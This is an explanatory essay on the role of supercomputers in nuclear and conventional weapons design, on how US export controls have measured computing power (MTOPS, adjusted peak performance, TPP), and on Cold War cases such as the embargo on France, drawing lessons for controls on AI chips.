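# Supercomputers in Weapons Design and What Their History Implies for Controls on AI Computing

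## What do weapons designers compute, and how is computing power measured?

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time, built to run large numerical calculations. Weapons designers have used such machines since 1945, and for about sixty years the United States has restricted exports of fast computers, partly to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. American officials now apply much the same argument to AI chips. An AI cluster links thousands of these chips through a fast network so that they can work on one job, and the largest clusters are far faster than the machines the older rules covered. How relevant the earlier history is to the newer controls depends a good deal on what designers compute and what the official measures of computing speed count.

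### Simulation codes

A simulation code is a program that computes the behaviour of a physical system, such as air flowing over a missile or a metal plate under shock. The laws of physics describe quantities like pressure and temperature, which have a value at every point in space and time. No computer can store infinitely many values, so the programmer divides space into a grid of small cells and time into short steps. At each step, the code uses the values in each cell and its neighbours to compute the cell's values at the next step. It repeats this, often many thousands of times.

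Smaller cells show more detail, but the amount of computation rises steeply as they shrink. A weather model might cover a block of air 100 kilometres long, 100 wide and 10 high. With cells one kilometre on a side, the block contains 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 cells. If each time step covers two seconds, an hour of weather takes 1,800 steps, and the code performs 100,000 × 1,800 = 180 million cell updates.

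Halving the spacing to 500 metres doubles the number of cells in each of the three directions, which makes 800,000. The time step also has to shrink, to one second. In the simplest methods a cell exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours during a step, and if a sound wave could cross more than one cell in that time, the calculation would become unstable and give meaningless results. The hour now takes 3,600 steps, so the code performs 800,000 × 3,600 = 2.88 billion updates, sixteen times as many as with the original spacing.

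The factor of sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, once for each dimension of space and once for time. A grid ten times finer would take about 10,000 times as much computation. These are rules of thumb, since some methods permit longer time steps in exchange for more work at each one. They matter for any attempt to control computers by their speed, because a machine sixteen times faster only doubles the detail. A team with a slower machine can accept a coarser grid, wait longer, or drop a dimension. If an object is symmetrical about an axis, a two-dimensional slice may be enough, and halving the spacing there takes eight times as much computation. As a result, there is rarely a sharp speed threshold below which a design problem becomes impossible.

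### Military uses

The same techniques, and often the same equations, serve civilian and military work. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) lists weapons design alongside weather analysis, car-crash simulation, seismic prospecting for oil and gas, and drug design. A joint American and Russian group wrote it, and one member headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

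Nuclear weapons designers use computer codes to calculate how materials move and change under extreme pressure and heat, and how energy spreads through them. Aerodynamic codes calculate the lift, drag and heating of an aircraft or missile in flight. Other codes calculate how a shape scatters radio waves, and so how easily radar can detect it, or how much noise a submarine's hull and propeller send into the water. Codebreaking agencies also want very fast computers, though not for designing weapons.

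The public record is much more detailed for nuclear weapons than for other military uses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that the executive branch had named nuclear weapons, conventional weapons, cryptology and military operations as uses of fast computers. But officials had worked out how particular countries might use the computers, and at what level of performance, only for nuclear weapons. When GAO asked for the same information about missiles and about chemical, biological and conventional weapons, the Defense Department and other agencies had none to give.

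### Validation

A code produces numbers whether or not they are right. Some errors can be found within the calculation. If halving the grid spacing changes the answer a great deal, the grid was too coarse. But an answer can stop changing as the grid gets finer and still be wrong, because the equations leave something out or because nobody has measured how the material behaves under those conditions. The only remedy is validation, which means comparing a simulation's results with measurements from real tests to learn how far to trust it. Weather forecasters can do this with little effort by checking each forecast against the weather that follows. Car makers run crash tests, and aircraft designers use wind tunnels and flight tests.

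Designers of nuclear weapons have a harder time checking their simulations. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, pointed out that simulations of nuclear explosions rely on data and codes that come partly from actual tests. Few countries have carried out such tests, and they guard the results closely. A state without those results could buy the computer and still have no good way to tell whether its predictions were sound. Adjusting a code until it reproduces one known result helps only near that result, and confidence falls as the design moves further from any that has been tested.

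The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, reached a similar view in a June 1998 study that GAO summarised. It concluded that the benefit of a faster computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, more importantly, on whether the country had relevant, high-quality test data. India and Pakistan had both exploded nuclear devices underground the month before, and the department judged that they might now make better use of computers because they had test data to compare with the computed results.

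The department thought better computers could have the greatest effect on China's weapons programme, especially if a ban on all nuclear tests came into force. It expected them to contribute less to Russia's because Russia had tested so much; there, computers could mainly add confidence in the reliability of existing warheads. Test data make a simulation worth running, but a long series of tests also settles many of the questions that a designer would otherwise use a simulation to study. On this account, China had enough data to use a better computer well, but still had questions that it needed one to answer.

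### Double and low precision

The precision of each operation matters, as well as the number of operations. Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, which consist of significant digits and a scale factor. Double precision, or FP64, uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits. Low precision means 16, 8 or 4 bits, and the common 16-bit format keeps about three digits.

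The three-digit, 16-bit format cannot represent 2,049, so 2,048 plus 1 is rounded back down to 2,048. A program that keeps adding 1 will never get past that total. In double precision, the same thing happens only at about nine quadrillion. A simulation consists largely of adding tiny changes to large quantities, with each step starting from the rounded result of the last. Rounding errors can accumulate, and a small difference between two large pressures can vanish. Double precision is therefore the usual standard for physical simulation, though some codes, including some weather models, do much of their work in 32 bits.

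AI models can tolerate less precise arithmetic. A neural network's output depends on sums over many of its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so a small error in any one usually makes little difference. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly and can tolerate considerable noise, provided that the program keeps certain running totals at higher precision. Lower-precision numbers also take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. Chip designers have made use of this. Manufacturers normally advertise an AI chip's low-precision speed, and its double-precision speed can be far lower.

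### The official yardsticks

Export officials need a measure of computing power that they can calculate for any machine without running programs on it. American rules have introduced three such measures, one after another, and the last two are both still in force.

From August 1991 to April 2006, officials measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula called composite theoretical performance. In 1998, Congress was worried about sales of machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

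MTOPS had other problems besides inflation. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2006), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, explained why it had abandoned MTOPS. The formula no longer ranked computers correctly. It overstated the performance of systems made from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Calculating it sometimes required confidential details of a machine's design, and even with those details, experts could disagree about the answer.

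In 2005, the United States and Japan proposed a replacement measure, adjusted peak performance, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The members accepted it unanimously, and the United States put it into effect on 24 April 2006. The measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Each processor's score is the number of these operations it can perform per clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second and by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others. The computer's score is the sum of its processors' scores, expressed in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second.

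BIS calculated scores for several machines. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 billion cycles a second, with two operations per cycle, reaches 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A Cray XT3, a supercomputer that joined such processors through Cray's own network, scored 6.39 with 4,096 of them. If the same kind of processor was instead used in ordinary four-processor servers connected by Ethernet, only one server counted under the rules, so the score was 0.00624 however many servers there were. A cluster of 1,024 of these servers would have as many processors as the Cray but score about a thousandth as much.

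An ordinary network slows down a simulation in which neighbouring cells constantly exchange values, but rarely by anything like a factor of a thousand. The exemption also covered InfiniBand, a fast network that many supercomputers use. Adjusted peak performance could therefore greatly understate, from the beginning, the computing power a determined buyer could assemble. The measure is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes scores in weighted teraflops for its server processors.

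For AI chips the United States uses total processing performance, or TPP. It came in with the rules of October 2023, where it replaced an earlier product of bit length and speed, as the law firm Wiley noted in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The Federal Register (2025), the American government's official journal, gives this definition for a single chip:

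TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts this step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs. A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the thresholds in the rules. A chip that does 300 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score.

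Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000. This figure follows from a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule's limit as 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 750 gives 16,000 per chip. At 16 bits, that corresponds to 500 trillion multiply-accumulates a second (2 × 500 × 16), or about one petaflop/s (a thousand million million operations a second). An analyst's estimate in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, which equates 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s, gives almost the same figure.

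All three yardsticks measure theoretical peak speed, not the speed a machine reaches on real applications. GAO noted in 1998 that a higher MTOPS figure meant greater raw performance in principle, but did not give a particular machine's actual performance on a given application. To update a cell, a processor must first fetch its values and those of its neighbours, and it computes nothing while it waits for memory or the network. The formulas contain no term for memory speed. Software matters as much as memory. Goodman and colleagues described a parallel computer from Intel, built largely from parts on open sale, whose hardware was "all but useless" without the system software on which the company had spent hundreds of man-years. BIS conceded that better software could sometimes double an application's speed on the same machine. BIS's weights of 0.9 and 0.3 make a rough allowance for efficiency,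 but TPP has no such adjustment and relies on the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

A TPP score also does not show the precision of a chip's arithmetic. A chip with 75 teraflops at 64 bits would score 4,800, the same as one with 300 teraflops at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the rules use the highest score. Adjusted peak performance is zero for any processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers, so a chip designed purely for AI could match the H100's TPP of 16,000 and still score zero on this older measure.

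## How much computing did past weapons need?

American weapons laboratories have usually bought the fastest computers on sale, so a list of their machines is a poor guide to how much computing a weapon requires. The weakest claim about a supercomputer's role is that designers used it. A stronger claim is that it helped them by giving an answer sooner, more cheaply or in finer detail. The strongest is that they needed it, because without it they could have produced only a much worse weapon or none at all. Export controls are easiest to justify if designers needed the supercomputer, but most of the published evidence is about whether they used one.

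### From punched cards to the Cray-1

The designers of the first atomic bombs had no electronic computer. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that opened in 1943 to build the bombs, "computer" was the job title of a person who did calculations. The first computers were women, some from the laboratory's townsite and others from the Women's Army Corps, according to the laboratory historian Nicholas Lewis. Their calculations replaced many live experiments.

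*Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) describes a group of about 25 people at Los Alamos who worked with mechanical desk calculators. They split each problem into parts they could work on at the same time, and often gave the same calculation to more than one person to catch mistakes. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory added IBM accounting machines. The most useful of these read two numbers from a punched card, multiplied them and punched the answer on the same card. One problem took about three months at first, but with better methods the laboratory later finished nine in the same time. Los Alamos had two different bomb designs ready in 27 months with this equipment.

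The US Army paid for the ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, but it came too late for the war. It began work on 10 December 1945, and its first problem came from Los Alamos, according to *December 1945*, a history article from the American Physical Society. The program is still classified but probably concerned the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. Lazarus and colleagues call it the first significant thermonuclear calculation. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised both the laboratory and the ENIAC's builders, arranged the job, which also gave the machine a thorough trial.

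The hydrogen bomb is the best early example of a weapon that required electronic computing. Edward Teller's wartime proposal required calculations that people with desk calculators could hardly attempt. For several years, Los Alamos physicists borrowed time on electronic computers in Philadelphia, New York, Washington and elsewhere. The laboratory completed its own computer, the MANIAC, in 1952, and the United States exploded its first full thermonuclear device that November. All these computers were extremely slow by later standards.

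The speeds in this table are rough estimates based on ratings in the Los Alamos history. It puts the ENIAC at about 500 operations a second and the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, at about 100,000 times that, or 50 million. It also rates the Cray-1 as 20 times as fast as the CDC 6600, a 1960s supercomputer, so the CDC 6600 ran at about 2.5 million operations a second.

| Machine | Period at work for Los Alamos | Operations a second (approximate) | Use |
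|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | from 1945 | 500 | First thermonuclear calculation; a model of nuclear fission |
| MANIAC | from 1952 | 15,000 | Implosion calculations in a few days |
| IBM 701 | from 1953 | 15,000 | First commercial machine for the laboratory's main calculations |
| IBM 7030 (Stretch) | 1960s | 750,000 | Main calculations; IBM and Los Alamos designed it together |
| CDC 7600 | 1970s | 12.5 million | Implosion calculations in a few hours |
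| Cray-1 | from 1976 | 50 million | The laboratory's fastest machine in 1977 |

An implosion calculation, which follows the inward collapse of a bomb's core, had taken several months on the punched-card machines. Each new computer shortened that time and let designers try more variations. The laboratory wanted to try as many as it could, and it doubled its computing capacity every two years from 1952 to about 1970.

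*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study of computer exports (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), gives the Cray-1's theoretical peak as 160 million floating-point operations a second, which was higher than its working speed. A single AMD Opteron server processor from 2006 had a double-precision peak more than thirty times as high. Cray's next generations were faster, but not by enough to change the comparison much. A two-processor Cray Y-MP from the late 1980s was rated at 958 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and one processor of its successor, the C90, at 1,437 MTOPS. By 2004, ordinary desktop computers had ratings several times higher than either.

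By 2004, almost every weapon system in the American stockpile was at least twenty years old, so the designers had finished their work by about 1984. The designers' simulation codes generally modeled a weapon in two dimensions with simplified physics, and ran on machines much less capable than an office workstation of 2000. Many earlier designs had already left the stockpile by 2004.

Weapons designers needed so little computing because they could test their designs. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear explosions, and designers could correct their codes against the result of each one. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought computers could be "downright dangerous" to anyone who did not first make a rough estimate of the answer. Faster computers would not have corrected flaws in the models, codes and data, which are essentially impossible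 to eliminate, according to the laboratory's history.

### After the last test

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. It then began stockpile stewardship, which uses experiments and simulation to keep existing warheads reliable without nuclear explosions. The Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to supply the computers, and by 1998 it planned to spend nearly $2.5 billion on numerical simulation through 2004. By then it wanted a computer that could perform 100 trillion floating-point operations a second, about 625,000 times the peak speed of the Cray-1.

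The date was based on the ages of the weapons and the people who understood them. In Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998), the official in charge, Gilbert Weigand, said that half the weapons in the stockpile would have passed their design lifetimes by 2004, and that nobody knew what to expect when they did. The laboratories would also have lost half their institutional expertise by then. The department wanted the new codes running while experienced designers were still there to judge the results.

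Simulating how a warhead ages is harder than simulating its original design. A new warhead can be treated as symmetrical, but its parts may age unevenly, and a two-dimensional slice cannot represent damage on only one side. A select committee of the House of Representatives, which investigated China's acquisition of American technology in the late 1990s, said complete three-dimensional modelling required a million MTOPS or more. It considered machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional work, though it could not say exactly how useful. The three-dimensional figure is 100 to 500 times higher. This is roughly the increase to expect if a grid has a few hundred cells along each side, since adding a third dimension then multiplies the number of cells by a few hundred.

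A million MTOPS was about a thousand times the rating of the two-processor Y-MP. No warhead in the American stockpile could have been designed with that much computing. The United States wanted it to replace nuclear test explosions after giving them up, so that it could still certify old or modified warheads with confidence.

Demand for computing kept growing. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, a 2023 trade-press article, describes El Capitan, a $600 million machine for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with a planned speed of more than two exaflop/s (2,000 petaflop/s) at double precision. The article quotes a National Academies report on why even such machines leave some questions open. Making a three-dimensional simulation of detonating explosive ten times finer takes a thousand times the memory and at least ten times as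 long to run. A thousand times as many processors could handle the extra cells in parallel, but the extra time steps must still run one after another because each starts from the result of the last. A simulation that takes several weeks would therefore take a year or more.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had earlier found that a lack of money could cause the stewardship computing programme to miss its weapons milestones, perhaps altogether. The board still described a predictive capability for nuclear weapons design as a goal. The United States had the most test data and some of the fastest computers in the world, but it could not yet trust simulation alone for a new design.

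Even for an ageing stockpile, the need for supercomputers depends partly on policy. Goodman and colleagues judged that a country following the US approach would need the most powerful computers available to maintain confidence in its weapons without tests, but that other countries could adopt simpler safety measures requiring far less computing. A government needs less computing if it accepts more doubt about its warheads or leaves proven designs unchanged.

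### What a foreign programme would need

In its June 1998 study, the Energy Department stressed the value of test data and expected China to gain most. It put the useful range of computing power for India and Pakistan, which had conducted nuclear tests that May, at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The department thought a country building its first nuclear weapons would probably manage only rudimentary ones of comparatively simple design, for which, according to GAO's summary, personal computers were adequate.

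*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) recounts that Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. Glenn and others worried that Iraq, Iran, Libya or North Korea would use supercomputers in place of physical tests, a fear that shaped the debate for a decade. He was right that a first weapon need not be tested. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test, relying on laboratory experiments, desk calculators and punched cards. But that precedent also weakens the case for withholding supercomputers from newcomers, because a state that will settle for a crude weapon doesn't need one. The Next Platform points out that India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs without being leaders in supercomputing.

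The Stanford study reached much the same conclusion three years before the Energy Department. It states that the belief in an enormous computing requirement for nuclear weapons "is not and never was true". The study concluded that first-generation weapons could be designed on systems below 1,500 MTOPS, but that for second and later generations a country needed at least 1,500 MTOPS and also had to conduct tests. It added that without test data, no computer then available was likely to be enough.

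The 1,500 MTOPS figure is hard to reconcile with the American record. One MTOPS is roughly equivalent to a million floating-point operations a second, so the Cray-1 had about a tenth of that computing power, and the CDC 7600 had even less. American designers used these machines and slower ones to develop several generations of thermonuclear weapons. The study's method may explain the discrepancy. To find minimum requirements, Goodman and colleagues asked practitioners for the smallest configuration they would need, then looked up its rating. They had time to do this for only a small fraction of the applications they reviewed. Such interviews are a reasonable way to learn what a designer in 1995 would have accepted, but they cannot establish a physical minimum. A country able to test as freely as the United States once did could probably manage with less computing power. A country able to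 conduct only a few tests might want much more, to learn as much as possible from each one.

China was between these cases, since it had some test data but had agreed by 1998 to stop testing. The House committee accepted that designing nuclear warheads did not require fast computers, but it judged machines of 2,000 MTOPS and above useful for the work. It also thought that stolen American test data would greatly reduce the computer performance China needed. If so, leaked data could undo much of the effect of a hardware limit.

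### Aircraft and other conventional weapons

The best evidence on conventional weapons comes from the same Stanford interviews, because they recorded both the computer a team had used and the smallest one it thought would have been enough. The figures below are in MTOPS.

| Project | Machine used | Smallest machine judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for an advanced stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
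| F-22 fighter | 958 | probably 189 |
| A candidate design for a multi-service strike aircraft, mid-1990s | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Analysis of flight-test images | 3,439 | 6, with very limited results |

Lockheed designed the F-117A, the first operational stealth aircraft. Its senior computing specialists estimated that a VAX-11/780 minicomputer would have just met their needs, with less than a two-hundredth of the power of the IBM mainframe they were said to have used. The account that gives this estimate dates the design to 1978–80 but names the mainframe as an IBM 3090, which IBM did not announce until 1985, so either the date or the machine must be wrong. This error does not undermine the VAX estimate, since the VAX was already on sale in 1978.

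Goodman and colleagues attribute the F-117A's flat facets to the frequencies of the radars the aircraft had to avoid. Many people believed that its designers used facets because they lacked the computing power to handle curves, which Goodman and colleagues call a myth. They thought a country trying to copy the aircraft would have more trouble with advanced composite materials than with computing.

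The F-22 is harder to classify. It had to evade more kinds of radar and also manoeuvre as a fighter, so its designers had to optimise radar reflection and airflow together. They used a Cray Y-MP. The study says that the older IBM mainframe, rated at 189 MTOPS, could probably have done the work, and that the Cray was more economical because long runs leave expensive engineers and facilities idle. A few sentences later, it says that such an aircraft could not be designed without high-performance computing, because lesser machines could not process the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. Both statements can be true only if the IBM counts as high-performance, and by 1995 many workstations were well past its level.

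The strike-aircraft project is better evidence of a real minimum. Its team had started on a 3,485-MTOPS machine, which it considered just sufficient. But the team's current computer was less than a twentieth as powerful as the fastest then available, which exceeded 100,000 MTOPS.

Computing speed is a firmer requirement when results are needed by a deadline. A designer can leave a wing calculation running all weekend, but a missile-defence radar needs its results before the missile arrives. The House committee put some processing of radar images at 32,000 to 115,000 MTOPS. Weather forecasts also have to be ready in time to use. The committee gave 200 MTOPS for a typical global model with a 75-mile grid, but more than 10,000 for the tactical models, with a 30-mile grid, that military planners use. These figures are for military operations, though, so they are weak evidence of how much computing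 is needed to design a weapon.

### An exaggerated role or an enabling technology?

Jack Worlton argued in *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons* (1990) that people had exaggerated the part supercomputers played in nuclear weapons. Some of the best evidence for his position is in the hardware chapter he wrote for the Los Alamos history, which records how much his colleagues achieved with punched cards and machines that performed a few thousand operations a second.

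The Defense Department took the opposite view. Its list of militarily critical technologies described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare that was also important in developing and using weapons of mass destruction. The department credited computing with lower costs and more effective weapons, and expected the benefits to grow as simulation replaced more physical testing. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American engineers designed the GBU-28, a new bomb for deeply buried bunkers, and had it in use within weeks, with simulation to predict its performance. Johnston also credits fast computers with a key role in stealth aircraft, infrared missile trackers, airborne lasers and rocket motors.

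The Commerce Department, which issues export licences, agreed with the sceptics. It told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, and that many security applications ran well enough on machines too common to control. When GAO asked for supporting research, Commerce cited only the 1995 Stanford study, which it had paid for and Defense had co-sponsored. The researchers had about three months to complete the study, and acknowledged that their data on applications were inadequate. GAO also objected that American law allowed the government to restrict technologies that were not choke points.

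Much of this dispute is about whether computers were necessary or only helpful. A technology can enable a better weapon, or a quicker one, without being indispensable to it, and the Defense Department's examples mostly support the weaker claim that computers helped. Practitioners rarely think about the minimum they need. Goodman and colleagues found that engineers nearly always considered their current computer barely adequate, because they enlarged their problems to fill each new machine. Meanwhile, the minimum for any fixed problem tended to fall as algorithms improved. A survey of machines in use will therefore overstate how much computing the work requires, and by more each year.

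Even surveys of use did not show most defence work running on the largest machines. The Stanford team reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and concluded that most needed less than the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS that it already considered impossible to control. The House committee later found that nearly 44 per cent of American defence applications ran below 7,000 MTOPS. That figure gives each application equal weight, however, and some of the work above 7,000 MTOPS was critical. The committee warned that an application's MTOPS requirement did not measure its importance.

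In their 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the Stanford researchers looked for applications that were extremely important to national security, that a country of concern would be likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer severely without a level of computing the United States could actually withhold. There were many military uses of fast computers, but the researchers found it increasingly difficult to identify any that strongly met all of these conditions.

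## Who sought American computers for weapons work during the Cold War?

American officials had to decide whether to sell fast computers to both friendly and hostile weapons laboratories. Britain's laboratory could buy them. France's could not buy the fastest models after May 1965. The Soviet Union could buy very little, and India was allowed one machine for weather forecasting, on strict conditions. All four countries went on to build or keep nuclear arsenals, so the refusals plainly did not prevent any country from doing so. It is harder to tell whether they delayed a programme or changed its direction.

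### Britain

American law restricted nuclear cooperation with other countries but made an exception for Britain. Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston used American computers, including an IBM Stretch, which IBM and Los Alamos had designed together. Because Washington let Britain buy them, the British case is not evidence of what a refusal would have done. Britain exploded its first thermonuclear device on 15 May 1957, and IBM delivered the first Stretch only in 1961, so the British hydrogen bomb did not depend on that machine, though later warheads may have benefited from it.

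### France and the Control Data machines

France tested its first nuclear weapon on 13 February 1960. The weapons division of its atomic energy commission, the CEA, had done some of the complex calculations on early computers from the French manufacturer Bull, according to CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016). A few years later, the division's design centre at Limeil, near Paris, was using American computers, including its own Stretch.

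Meanwhile, Washington was becoming less willing to help France. According to the historian Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), it had already refused France an inertial guidance system in 1958–59, and in August 1963 President Kennedy made any American assistance depend on France's nuclear policy and its integration into NATO. In April 1964 a presidential directive, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*, instructed the agencies that licensed exports to withhold anything likely to significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French strategic nuclear effort, or to identify the United States as a major supplier. Cooperation on non-strategic matters was to continue.

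That same year Control Data announced its 6000 series and IBM its largest System/360 models, and the CEA was interested in both. Around the end of 1964 the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, was considering two computer sales to France and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he urged quick approval of the uranium, because the amount mattered little to the French programme and the two governments had a signed agreement. He made no recommendation on the computers. No agreement covered them, so the issue was largely whether blocking the sales would hamper the French enough to justify interfering in trade. Even with the directive in place, Rusk found that issue "complex and difficult".

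In May 1965 Washington refused the licence. The French and American finance ministers, Michel Debré and Henry Fowler, reached a compromise in October 1966 that let the civil side of the CEA buy American machines again. It acquired a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The embargo now covered only the weapons division. According to Mounier-Kuhn, by 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States, including seven from the Control Data series that the weapons designers had been unable to buy.

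### How the dispute ended

The ban on the weapons division lasted into the 1970s, though by then it fitted badly with the rest of American policy. The Nixon administration had secretly begun to help the French nuclear programme. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* suggests that the help was probably kept secret because other allies might have asked for the same. By 1975 American and French officials were meeting to discuss missiles and the safety of nuclear weapons, yet the rules still forbade selling an advanced computer to French weapons designers.

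The French wanted a CDC 7600, the model that Los Alamos used for its main calculations in the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, had told them in 1974 that Washington would view a request sympathetically, and the Defense Department had indicated that it saw no problem, so they ordered one. Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975. The officials handling the application balked because their only guidance was the 1964 directive and the Debré–Fowler letters. IBM also objected, because the government had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden, and now a competitor seemed about to make one.

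Two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, reviewed the matter for him in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They noted that Fowler had justified the embargo partly by the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty forbade its members to encourage or take part in anyone else's banned tests, but the advisers saw little basis for applying that rule to the sale of a computer. They proposed that the President approve the sale of one advanced computer and let the French choose the maker, which would also address IBM's complaint. Kissinger rejected the proposal.

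By the spring of 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he recommended an exception for the CDC 7600 or a comparable American machine. He expected it to be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them underground. But the French programme was now so advanced that he thought a refusal would not prevent France from developing its forces further, "though it may slow that process somewhat". The French might improvise by combining several less advanced American computers that they already owned. He also wanted to use the approval to win French cooperation on other matters, including tighter rules for civil nuclear exports. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

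Kissinger's estimate is the most direct official judgement of how effective the embargo was. He was arguing for the sale, so he had reason to play down the effect of refusing it, but he still allowed for some delay. However, his estimate applies only to 1976, more than seven years after France's first thermonuclear test.

### Did the refusal delay the French hydrogen bomb?

France took eight and a half years to go from its first nuclear test to its first thermonuclear test, longer than any of the four countries that had done so before. The refusal of 1965 falls within that period, so it is an obvious possible cause of the delay. The test dates below come from *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008). Pierre Billaud directed the Limeil centre from 1962 to 1966.

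| Country | First nuclear test | First thermonuclear test | Interval | American computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | Its own |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years | Barred |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | Allowed |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | Barred |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | Allowed, except the fastest from 1965 |

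China was the quickest of the five countries, even though a US trade embargo prevented it from buying American computers. Access to these computers therefore does not seem to have determined how quickly each country progressed. However, five countries are far too few for a proper comparison, and the later ones had the advantage of knowing that such weapons worked.

Billaud blames the delay mainly on the French government. The Defence Ministry, which controlled the money, refused to fund thermonuclear research and wanted fission weapons, which it could have sooner. De Gaulle confirmed that choice for the submarine force in May 1963. He became impatient only when he realised that China might overtake France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test no later than 1968. Limeil's physicists were also missing a basic idea about how a thermonuclear weapon could work. They found it in April 1967, and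 that September a hint from a senior British weapons scientist confirmed that they were on the right track. Billaud thinks the hint saved a month or two.

He counts computers among the advantages France had over the American designers of the late 1940s. The idea came partly from calculations in early 1967 at Limeil, where an engineer noticed an effect he could not explain. The CEA's civil side did not receive its CDC 6600 until several months later, so even secret use of that machine could not account for the breakthrough.

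Some evidence suggests that the American refusal may have slowed the French work. In June 1965, a month after the refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion group asked for all of the centre's computing power to develop a new simulation code. Billaud would not give up the other work. He thought the group needed a concept rather than a better code, and he removed the group's head from his post. With a CDC 6600, the centre might have done both. The decisive idea began with an odd result in a calculation, so more calculations might have produced it earlier.

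The gain in speed would have been modest, though. By the Los Alamos ratings, the CDC 6600 was a little over three times as fast as a Stretch, which is not enough to halve the grid spacing even in two dimensions. The new machine would have allowed more runs a week or a somewhat finer grid, but not a new kind of calculation.

Billaud does not list an American embargo among the causes of the delay. He is not a neutral witness, since he lost his post at Limeil in 1966 and thinks ministers treated the scientists unfairly, but that grievance gave him good reason to mention an embargo if it had held his team back. The embargo probably accounts for at most a few months of the delay, which lasted years for other reasons.

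### The Plan Calcul

The French government launched the Plan Calcul, de Gaulle's programme to build up a French computer industry, in 1966, and by the end of the year had set up a new manufacturer, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). Popular accounts often trace the plan to the refusal of 1965, and the timing fits. But France had another grievance from 1964, when the American company General Electric took control of Bull, the country's main computer maker. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, places the plan within de Gaulle's wider policy of national independence.

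According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan aimed to produce a mid-range line of business machines. If it had been mainly an answer to the embargo, one would expect a very fast scientific computer instead. A large computer called the P4 remained a vague project, and the P3, which became the Iris 80, was about level with a model well below the 360/91 in IBM's range. None of these machines gave the weapons division a substitute for the one it had wanted. Washington had also lifted the civil embargo by the time CII was in business. Still, the refusal may well have helped win political support for the plan. The government had hoped to avoid running the industry as a state arsenal, but it ended up as the industry's financier, entrepreneur and customer.

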